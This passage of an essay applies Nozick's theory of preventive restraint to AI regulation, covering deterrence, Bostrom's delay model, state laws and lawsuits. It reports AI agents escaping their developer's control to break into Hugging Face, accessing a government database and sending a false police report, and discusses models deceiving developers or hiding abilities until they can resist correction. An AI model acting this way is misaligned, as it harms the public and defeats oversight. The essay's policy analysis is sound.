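It seems more reasonable to have the public make its case first, but to require less proof from it. The public would have to produce specific grounds for concern about the kind of system in question, such as a failed alignment test or an earlier break-in. The developer would then have to show that it had dealt with the problem. Forecasts alone seem too uncertain to count as specific grounds, though a median estimate of 10 per cent for a disaster on that scale is a good reason to demand the tests.

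Somebody must also judge whether the developer has shown enough, and in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra that was OpenAI itself. Jackson credits the company for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Nozick's account of life without a state gives a reason to agree, because people there judge their own cases badly. OpenAI ruled against itself this time, but one such ruling is little evidence of what it would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

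## What if waiting makes later restraint impossible?

A developer that the public leaves alone this year may be much harder to stop next year, so restraint may no longer work once there is enough evidence to justify it. By then, the developer's models may defend its computers better than any government can attack them, or the developer may have put copies of the models in twenty countries.

Nozick raises this objection against himself (pp. 128–129). Suppose B's protective agency is growing, and A fears what B will do with its strength. Under the further-decision test, A must wait until B decides to do wrong, but by then A may be far weaker than B or unable to resist at all. The objection is that A should not have to stand aside at the only time when it could succeed.

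Nozick replies that it is "not absurd" to say that A may not interfere, even though A will be in "a less strong position later". He attaches two conditions: the early stages of B's growth must not commit B to any later wrong, and B must have good, non-aggressive reasons for what it does.

That modest claim doesn't quite meet the objection, which includes the possibility that A might be unable to resist at all. If my neighbour buys a fierce dog, my position is weaker, but I can still build a fence. But if he is about to take control of every police force in the country, I can do nothing once he has them.

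### A right to keep everyone else weak

A few pages earlier (p. 121), Nozick gives a better reason for making A wait. If people could use force whenever someone else's growing stronger threatened their later safety, the dominant agency could forbid its clients to switch to a rival and forbid small agencies to unite. But a man could also forbid his neighbours to form an agency, since it would leave him less safe, and everyone could forbid everyone else to gain strength.

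Nozick accepts that A loses something, but the loss does not entitle A to use force. John Locke had held that people who band together do not injure the freedom of those who stay out. Nozick answers in an endnote that they do injure the outsiders' security, because outsiders become less able to defend their rights (p. 341).

He also works out what two self-interested people would do if no moral rule held them back (pp. 122–124). Each can join an agency or stay out, and anyone who joins can also try to stop the other from joining a different one. In his illustrative scores, they get 5 each if both join and tolerate each other. If only one tries to stop the other, he gets 6 and the other gets 4. Trying to stop the other is never worse than tolerating him, so both try and get 5 each.

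Suppose living without any agencies would be worth 7 to each of them. Both would then prefer that neither joined, but joining while the other stays out is worth 10, so both join. Nozick adds that nobody can easily force them into the better outcome. To become strong enough to do so, a person would first have to combine with others and gain power, which is what that person was trying to prevent.

Two governments that fear each other's AI may each prefer a world in which neither has superintelligence to one in which both do. But a government that tried to stop everyone else from building it might decide that it needed the most powerful AI to succeed.

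### Harm that nobody can undo

People who wait can usually still respond after the harm is done. The police can arrest a robber after the robbery, and a court can make him compensate his victim. Neither is possible after a disaster that kills everyone.

The risk of irreversible harm cannot by itself justify an exception to the further-decision test, though. Murder is irreversible, so if that risk were enough, the public could confine anyone who seemed likely to kill, and the test would protect hardly anyone it was meant to protect. The case for an exception is stronger when a harm would leave nobody able to respond, whereas after one murder the rest of the town can still catch the killer and lock their doors.

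Even then, the size of the harm does not show that B has decided to do wrong. A company with honest plans meets Nozick's two conditions whether it will be unstoppable in three years or always easy to stop. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to override the test, but it does not show that the company fails it. Nozick left open whether rights may be overridden to prevent a catastrophe (p. 30). If they never may, people may have to watch someone become able to rule them forever, as long as he has not yet chosen to, which is very hard to accept. But if rights may be overridden, anyone who can describe a frightening enough future has an excuse to use force now, so the exception would need strong evidence about the particular case.

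None of this protects a developer whose system could do the harm without any further wrong decision, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The public does not have to wait for a decision then, and how much risk the public must accept depends partly on whether the harm is irreversible. A one in a thousand chance of an accident may be tolerable if the company can repair the damage, but it is much harder to defend if nobody would survive.

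### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, argues that superintelligence belongs in the second group. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares building it to launching a space probe. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. NASA had planned for mistakes by making the lander able to receive corrections, but this mistake destroyed that ability.

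A later probe, the Mars Observer, fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked and built up during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness when testing the probe on Earth.

Yudkowsky's argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. People can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone.
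2. They must then rely on what they have learned when they build AI that is strong enough to do so.
3. The stronger system will differ in ways that matter, partly because it can work out that it would succeed if it turned on them.
4. If the lessons fail to carry over, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

We face a similar difficulty with people. If we lend a man ten dollars and he pays it back, we learn little about whether he would return a billion, because he can tell that only the billion is worth stealing.

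Yudkowsky counts all the preparation for superintelligence as a single attempt. France similarly prepared for a German invasion in the 1930s by building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, reforming its army and planning for several kinds of attack. When the Germans came through the Ardennes forest in 1940, France had no chance to go back and fortify it. Yudkowsky's view still allows that we can learn from weaker systems and survive some mistakes with superintelligence.

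The strongest criticism is that this leaves out how much people can learn beforehand. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, agrees that some attempts will be critical. But he thinks the chance of catastrophe at each level of capability depends heavily on what people have done with weaker systems. They can study those systems' faults, use them for safety research and strengthen the world's defences. He expects this work to reduce the danger substantially, and the essay doesn't show that it won't.

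This criticism seems right. The finality of a failure affects how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. Viking 1 itself landed safely on Mars on NASA's first attempt. The analogies also can't settle how closely future AI will resemble today's, which is what Yudkowsky and his critics mostly disagree about.

His argument still weakens a common defence of risky industries, that they become safer by learning from accidents. Aviation did this over many decades and many crashes. AI developers can learn only from accidents small enough to survive. They may also not know beforehand which training run is critical, since each new model may seem only a little stronger than the last. Under a rule that required waiting for the critical run, the public could therefore miss it.

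### One state against another's project

Suppose one government is close to building superintelligence, and a rival believes that nobody will be able to resist whoever owns it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the rival to act. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to disable the project, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by physical attack as a last resort.

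The proposal rests partly on a forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise reads the original paper as predicting that states will use force because they fear for their survival. The prediction may well be correct, but it does not show that states would be entitled to use force, since many predictable wars have been wrong.

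Other critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), mutual deterrence would at least slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open how likely such a regime is and whether it would last. It adds that, with some changes, the regime could come to resemble one in which countries monitor each other closely and can halt dangerous work.

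In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the deterrence plan needs several assumptions to hold at once. He also points out that superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who is not building it, even if it does not threaten humanity. The plan therefore responds to two dangers that Nozick's test treats differently.

One danger is that a government will use its AI to dominate others. That depends on a decision it may not have made, so its rivals have no right to attack merely because they will soon be weaker. The other danger is that the AI will escape everyone's control. If that could happen without a further wrong decision, the project is like Nozick's countdown, and others may have a right to stop it if the risk is high enough. A rival government would be tempted to cite this danger when it really feared losing its lead.

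Modern ethicists of war mostly agree with Nozick about the first danger. Michael Walzer, probably the best known of them, allows a state to strike first when an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and has made waiting much more dangerous. He therefore gives some weight to the loss of later defence, but only alongside evidence of intention and preparation. A government that trains a powerful model to run its hospitals shows neither, but it would show both if it announced that it would use the model to disarm its neighbours.

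David Luban argues that allowing every state to wage preventive war would make war far too common. Two rivals could each cite the other's growth, and each would have more reason to strike because the other was allowed to. This is close to Nozick's worry about a right to keep everyone else weak. Luban makes an exception for rogue states, whose record of violence and militarism gives others better evidence of what they will do with new weapons. But a government's record is weak evidence about whether its AI will escape control, since a peaceful democracy could lose control of a model as easily as a dictatorship could.

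Jeff McMahan asks what the people killed in a preventive war have done to lose their protection against attack. Soldiers whose country has not yet attacked anyone may have done very little. An electrician at a data centre has usually done even less. McMahan does not rule out preventive war altogether, but David Rodin argues that neither self-defence nor a calculation of the consequences can justify it, partly because nobody can forecast its results well enough.

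These objections are strongest against missile strikes. Sabotage that ruins a training run and hurts nobody only destroys property and delays a project, so a state might be permitted to do it if it pays compensation. But the state being sabotaged may not know that the damage will stop there, and may mistake an attack on its computers for the start of a war. The sabotage could also hurt people if, for example, a hospital depends on the same power supply.

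In a related puzzle, Nozick asks his readers to explain why a country's excuse fails (p. 342). The country forbids its neighbour to arm, annexes it, and claims that the protection it now gives the neighbour's citizens is their compensation. The best answer is probably that a right to prohibit something dangerous requires compensation, but offering compensation doesn't create that right when the neighbour has merely armed. Annexation also takes much more than safety requires. A government would be making the same excuse if it wrecked a rival's peaceful AI project and then offered the rival cheap access to the government's own models.

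### The cost of delay

If a project would have saved lives, stopping it also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. His comparison of launching now with never launching leaves out launching later, so he then asks how long it would be worth waiting for the technology to become safer.

In this model, everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, which falls from *m*₀ before the launch to a much lower *m*₁ after a successful one. The probability *p* that a launch kills everyone falls as safety research advances. Another year's delay therefore raises life expectancy only while *p* is falling by more than about *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁ a year. With Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 years before the launch and 1,400 after it, *m*₀ is 2.5 per cent and *m*₁ about 0.07 per cent.

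Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. Delay is worthwhile if the risk is falling by more than about 1.2 percentage points a year. If research halves the risk every year, the best time to launch is after about four years, when the risk has fallen to 3 per cent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years, and the risk at launch is still about 19 per cent. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting, and the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

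Bostrom finds the same pattern across a wide range of figures. Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. If the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. Discounting later years of life by 3 per cent a year generally lengthens the best delay. Assuming that life would also be much better after a successful launch shortens it.

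The model gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which probably overstates the harm of short delays. In a world of eight billion people, that rate means 200 million deaths a year, whereas the actual rate of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a wait of five years. The difference narrows over a longer delay, because the same people grow old.

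Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. But he does not estimate how likely such progress is, though it could change his answer more than most of the factors he models. He also cautions that judging the best timeline overall would require including important factors he leaves out.

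People may also care about more than their own remaining years. Häggström is 58, so he has fewer years to lose than most people and more to gain from a cure for ageing. He still calls the case for pressing ahead in present circumstances abhorrent.

The dying have a weaker claim under Nozick's theory than Bostrom's arithmetic suggests. Nozick holds that failing to provide people with something they badly need does not violate their rights (p. 30). A ban goes further, because it stops a company that is willing to supply the medicine. But a patient has no right to have his medicine made by a process that may kill the neighbours. If the neighbours have a right to stop the process, the patient's need does not remove that right, though it gives them a strong reason to look for a safer process and to delay no longer than they must.

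For many of the figures Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This plan is attractive because researchers can learn more from the system itself than from guesses about it. But the pause would come when the developer was already very powerful and its rivals were close behind. If the developer then decided not to pause, outsiders might, like A in Nozick's example, become entitled to act only when they were no longer able to.

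## Which limits on AI training could be justified in advance?

Lawmakers have so far asked AI developers mainly for plans, tests and reports. None of the main laws on powerful models forbids companies from training one, whatever the model's size. Proposals for outright limits come from researchers, campaigners and, since November 2026, plaintiffs in court. Milder measures need less justification, but Nozick's further-decision test applies even to the mildest.

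### Safety plans and incident reports

California's law on powerful AI models, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

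These large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. For each violation, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer, which is less than 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue.

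New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a final version closer to California's law. That version also lets a new state office make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

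The further-decision test would rule out even these duties if developers could do harm only by later deciding to do wrong. The duties pass because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, which may happen without a further wrong decision. It also includes a model giving expert help to someone making a biological weapon. That harm depends on the weapon-maker's choice, so this part of the law needs a different justification, such as the duty of care we expect from a firm that sells dangerous viruses. This justification seems sufficient because writing down its precautions costs a rich company so little.

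The reporting rule may give the public less warning than it seems to. Apart from actual catastrophes, it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and a model deceiving its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the agents' deception met the condition for deception. Each company also writes its own safety plan, so a company that promises little is less likely to violate its plan.

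### Outside audits

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must undergo independent audits from 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors need proven expertise in the safety of such models and must have no financial conflicts of interest (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025).

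Audits address Nozick's worry that people judge their own cases badly. They restrain a developer only slightly more than a published plan does, and they give outsiders some reason to believe what the developer publishes. But the Illinois law requires "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper 2026), so an auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak plan. The company also chooses the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so victims cannot use it to sue a company that ignores its plan.

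### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold than California's law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer, require it to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the European market.

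A developer may argue that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees and designates the model as risky, the developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. The compute threshold therefore gives officials a reason to examine a model without settling whether it is dangerous. That seems the right way to use it, because officials can't tell from size alone whether a model is harmful. This approach also puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer, which has most of it.

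### Stopping one training run

California's law gives nobody the power to stop a training run, however badly the model does in tests. Suppose a legislature created that power. A developer then finds that a half-trained model breaks out of its isolated computers in 30 of 1,000 trials, and an official orders the company to pause the run until it fixes the fault.

This order fits Nozick's reasoning better than any other limit on training. It restrains one project because of evidence about that project, and the danger does not depend on anyone at the company deciding to do wrong. The order ends when the model passes a new test.

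A pause on training should probably also have a time limit. People would blame officials for a disaster but seldom for a medicine that arrived late, so officials would have a motive to keep asking for one more test. A pause might lapse after 30 days unless officials could show a court that the danger remained. Requiring the state to pay when a model it had paused turned out to be harmless would also give officials a reason to be careful, even where Nozick's principle of compensation would not require payment.

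### Caps and prohibitions

Some proposals would stop training before anyone had found a fault in a particular model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and less than the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) summarises the plan as collecting the specialised chips used for large AI models in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

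A cap this low would forbid runs of a size that companies have already completed without catastrophe, so its defenders cannot say that every run it stops is dangerous. Yudkowsky argues for a conservative limit because nobody knows how much further developers can go before something goes badly wrong. Governments reason the same way when they close all the land around a volcano that might erupt, though most of it will probably be safe.

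Rabinowitz's fairness argument, which requires a common restraint to leave each person better off, may support the cap better. If unlimited training were likely to kill everyone, a developer would be safer under a cap that also bound its rivals. If the danger were small, the cap would leave many developers worse off. A defender of the cap could instead argue that the threat of catastrophe overrides rights, but both arguments depend on how great the danger is.

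The cap would also need regular revision. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations today. The cap would have to fall each year to keep abilities level, and it would gradually come to restrict universities and small companies that nobody now regards as dangerous. Nozick would require compensation for those left worse off than normal, as well as for owners who had to give up their chips.

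Politicians have also proposed a national ban on new data centres until what Yudkowsky calls "sensible regulations" are in place. Yudkowsky told the ban's supporters that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad, and the supporters later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. The further-decision test counts against such a ban, because a data centre can serve hospitals or weather forecasters and endangers nobody until someone decides to use it for something dangerous.

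In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition might stop fewer training runs than the treaty, since companies could go on training ordinary models. But nobody can be sure beforehand which run will produce superintelligence, so legislators would have to add a compute threshold or a set of tests to let companies know which runs were forbidden.

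The condition about science fits Nozick's theory well, because it ends the ban when the danger ends. The condition about public support does not fit well, since Nozick would not let people forbid a project that scientists agreed was safe merely because they disliked it.

| Measure | What triggers it | Ground it needs | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and incident reports (California, New York) | In California, training above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | A duty of care to the people at risk | No fixed date; California reviews its definitions yearly |
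| Audits (Illinois) | Qualifying as a large developer | The same duty, with an outside check | No fixed date; audits recur yearly |
| Tests and risk reduction (EU) | Training above 10²⁵ operations | A risk serious enough to demand evidence | When the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Order to stop one run | A failed test | The run is dangerous in itself | When the model passes, or the order lapses |
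| Ban on new data centres | Plans to build one | Danger from whatever the data centres may later run | When regulations are in place |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations | Fairness, or catastrophe overriding rights | No fixed date |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Attempts to develop it | Fairness, or catastrophe overriding rights | On scientific consensus and public support |

### How courts restrain harm that has not happened

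Courts can sometimes act where legislatures have not. Someone who fears a wrong may ask for an anticipatory injunction, also called *quia timet* ("because he fears"). In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a leading English case, a paper manufacturer on the River Irwell needed clean water, and an alkali maker upstream was piling up chemical waste that would eventually ooze a harmful liquid. The manufacturer asked the court to act before any of the liquid reached the river.

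The judge, Mr Justice Pearson, refused. He required proof that the danger was imminent and the damage would be very substantial. Unless the danger was so close that nobody could doubt it, the claimant also had to show that he could not protect himself later if the court did nothing now. The liquid would not appear for some years, the alkali maker could keep it out of the river by taking care, and someone might meanwhile discover how to make it harmless. Pearson left the paper manufacturer free to sue again if the danger became imminent.

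Later judges have been more flexible. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1975), a man had cut into a slope, and erosion would in time have threatened a farmhouse. Like Nozick, the Court of Appeal set no fixed cutoff for how probable the harm must be. It held that a court should look for justice between the parties.

Like the alkali maker, an AI developer could promise to contain its models carefully and say it expects researchers to find ways of making them safer. Those are good arguments while outsiders can still return to court in time. The paper manufacturer could watch the waste heap and sue when the liquid began to run, but people may get no such warning from an AI system that hides what it can do. Pearson asked whether the claimant could protect himself later, and by that test earlier action is easier to justify against AI than against the waste heap, provided there is good evidence of the danger.

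In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reports that a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026, asking a Californian court to act early by stopping the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on the state's unfair competition law, which lets a court restrain someone who has broken it or "proposes to engage" in doing so.

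Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents besides the July break-in. In one, an AI agent gained access to an Australian government health database, and in another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly".

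Such an estimate is weak evidence of imminent danger because it doesn't specify the model, the date or how people would be harmed. Still, it makes dismissing the fear as fanciful awkward for Anthropic. But if courts relied heavily on such remarks, executives would learn to keep their worries to themselves. The order the plaintiffs want is also much broader than their evidence about particular systems. The first incidents they describe involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which are a poor reason to stop Google from training a model.

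### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, brought a narrower case against OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. He says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

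According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The second point is stronger, because a court has less reason to restrain a company if it has already fixed the fault. The complaint about being singled out is weaker. If six factories leak poison, the owner of one cannot demand to be left alone because the other five leak too, though he can ask why the state has not sued them.

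Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and to end what he calls a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. He also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the company and a connected foundation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The orders would matter far more, because they could prevent OpenAI from running tests that it cannot contain, without necessarily ending training.

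The suit follows a harm that has already happened, so it is easier to justify than one based only on a predicted harm. Part of it still concerns the future, since Bonta warns that another loss of control could threaten almost anything that depends on a computer. He also argues that the public should not bear the burden of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Rothbard would have put that burden on the people exposed to the risk. Bonta's view is more plausible here, because Hugging Face did nothing to create the danger and OpenAI could have prevented it.

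### What would a fair finding of danger require?

Every order to stop a training run depends on somebody's judgment that the run is dangerous. In chapter 5 of his book, Nozick holds that a person may resist, in self-defence, anyone who tries to judge him by an unreliable or unfair procedure. He also gives each person a right to information showing that the procedure is reliable and fair. The person must submit to a procedure that meets this standard, but he may resist if nobody will show him that it does (pp. 101–103).

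Nozick's idea about findings of guilt extends naturally to findings of danger, since officials may use force based on either, and either may be mistaken. A developer would then have a good complaint against an official who halted a training run after reading alarming headlines. The developer could reasonably demand to know which tests its model had to pass, how often safe models fail those tests, and who carried them out. It could also demand a chance to respond and a quick appeal to someone other than the official who gave the order.

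Requiring a model to fail two independent tests would reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, where one model in a hundred was dangerous and a test was right 80 per cent of the time, officials would flag about six safe models for each dangerous one they caught, instead of about 25. But they would catch only 64 per cent of the dangerous models instead of 80. In practice the tests would seldom be fully independent, because whatever causes an error in one may also cause an error in the other.

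A developer that withholds evidence weakens any objection that officials judged it on an incomplete record. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, OpenAI has little ground for that objection.

A developer also may not carry on training just because it has declared a procedure unfair. Nozick lets the dominant agency enforce its own judgment of which procedures are reliable, so for a company in a working legal system, the right to resist is in practice a right to contest the finding in court.

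### Law before harm or after it?

Yudkowsky argues that only law can prevent superintelligence from killing everyone. In a well-run state, he writes, people can predict and avoid official force, as they avoid jail by paying their taxes. Nobody can predict a lone attacker's violence in this way, and Yudkowsky thinks such violence would also fail, because if someone ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. A ban would have to apply everywhere, and Yudkowsky accepts that governments might have to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

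Nozick's theory gives the state no rights that individuals lack, so the best defense of this distinction between governments and private attackers rests on what each knows. Officials may be allowed to stop a dangerous run, but a frightened citizen who has seen neither the model nor its test results is like Nozick's tea-leaf reader. He is in no position to know that the run is dangerous, so others may stop him from acting on a guess.

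Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits and existing laws. In his view, rules written against imagined disasters also prevent useful inventions, and few people notice the benefits they never received. He makes an exception where there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

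Yudkowsky shares some of this outlook. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would usually leave the decision to them and the company. If it endangers people nearby, he would let different cities and countries try different laws. He favours a treaty on superintelligence because it could kill people on the other side of the planet. He would answer Thierer that nobody could bring a lawsuit after a disaster that killed everyone.

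Even if extinction is ruled out, waiting for lawsuits is risky because they fully deter a company only if it can pay the damages. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Thierer could reply that suits over small accidents, such as California's, will make developers more careful before a large one. That is plausible for careless testing, which is likely to cause small accidents first, but less so for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction.

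Thierer has a good reply to the point about predictability. A law against printing newspapers is perfectly predictable, and people can avoid punishment by not printing any. Yudkowsky concedes that predictable force can be terribly unjust, so his case for a ban has to rest on the danger. A worldwide ban would also remove a way of discovering mistakes, since no country could show that a looser rule was safe. Yudkowsky would answer that governments could repeal a mistaken ban but could not reverse extinction. That is true, but a body that supervised all the most powerful chips would itself have great power and might be reluctant to give it up.

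Both allow early restraint on strong enough evidence, so they disagree mainly about whether that evidence exists. A model that keeps breaking out of its test environment seems to meet Thierer's exception, at least for pausing that run. It is much harder to make a compelling case against every run above 10²⁴ operations, because companies have already completed many such runs without disaster.
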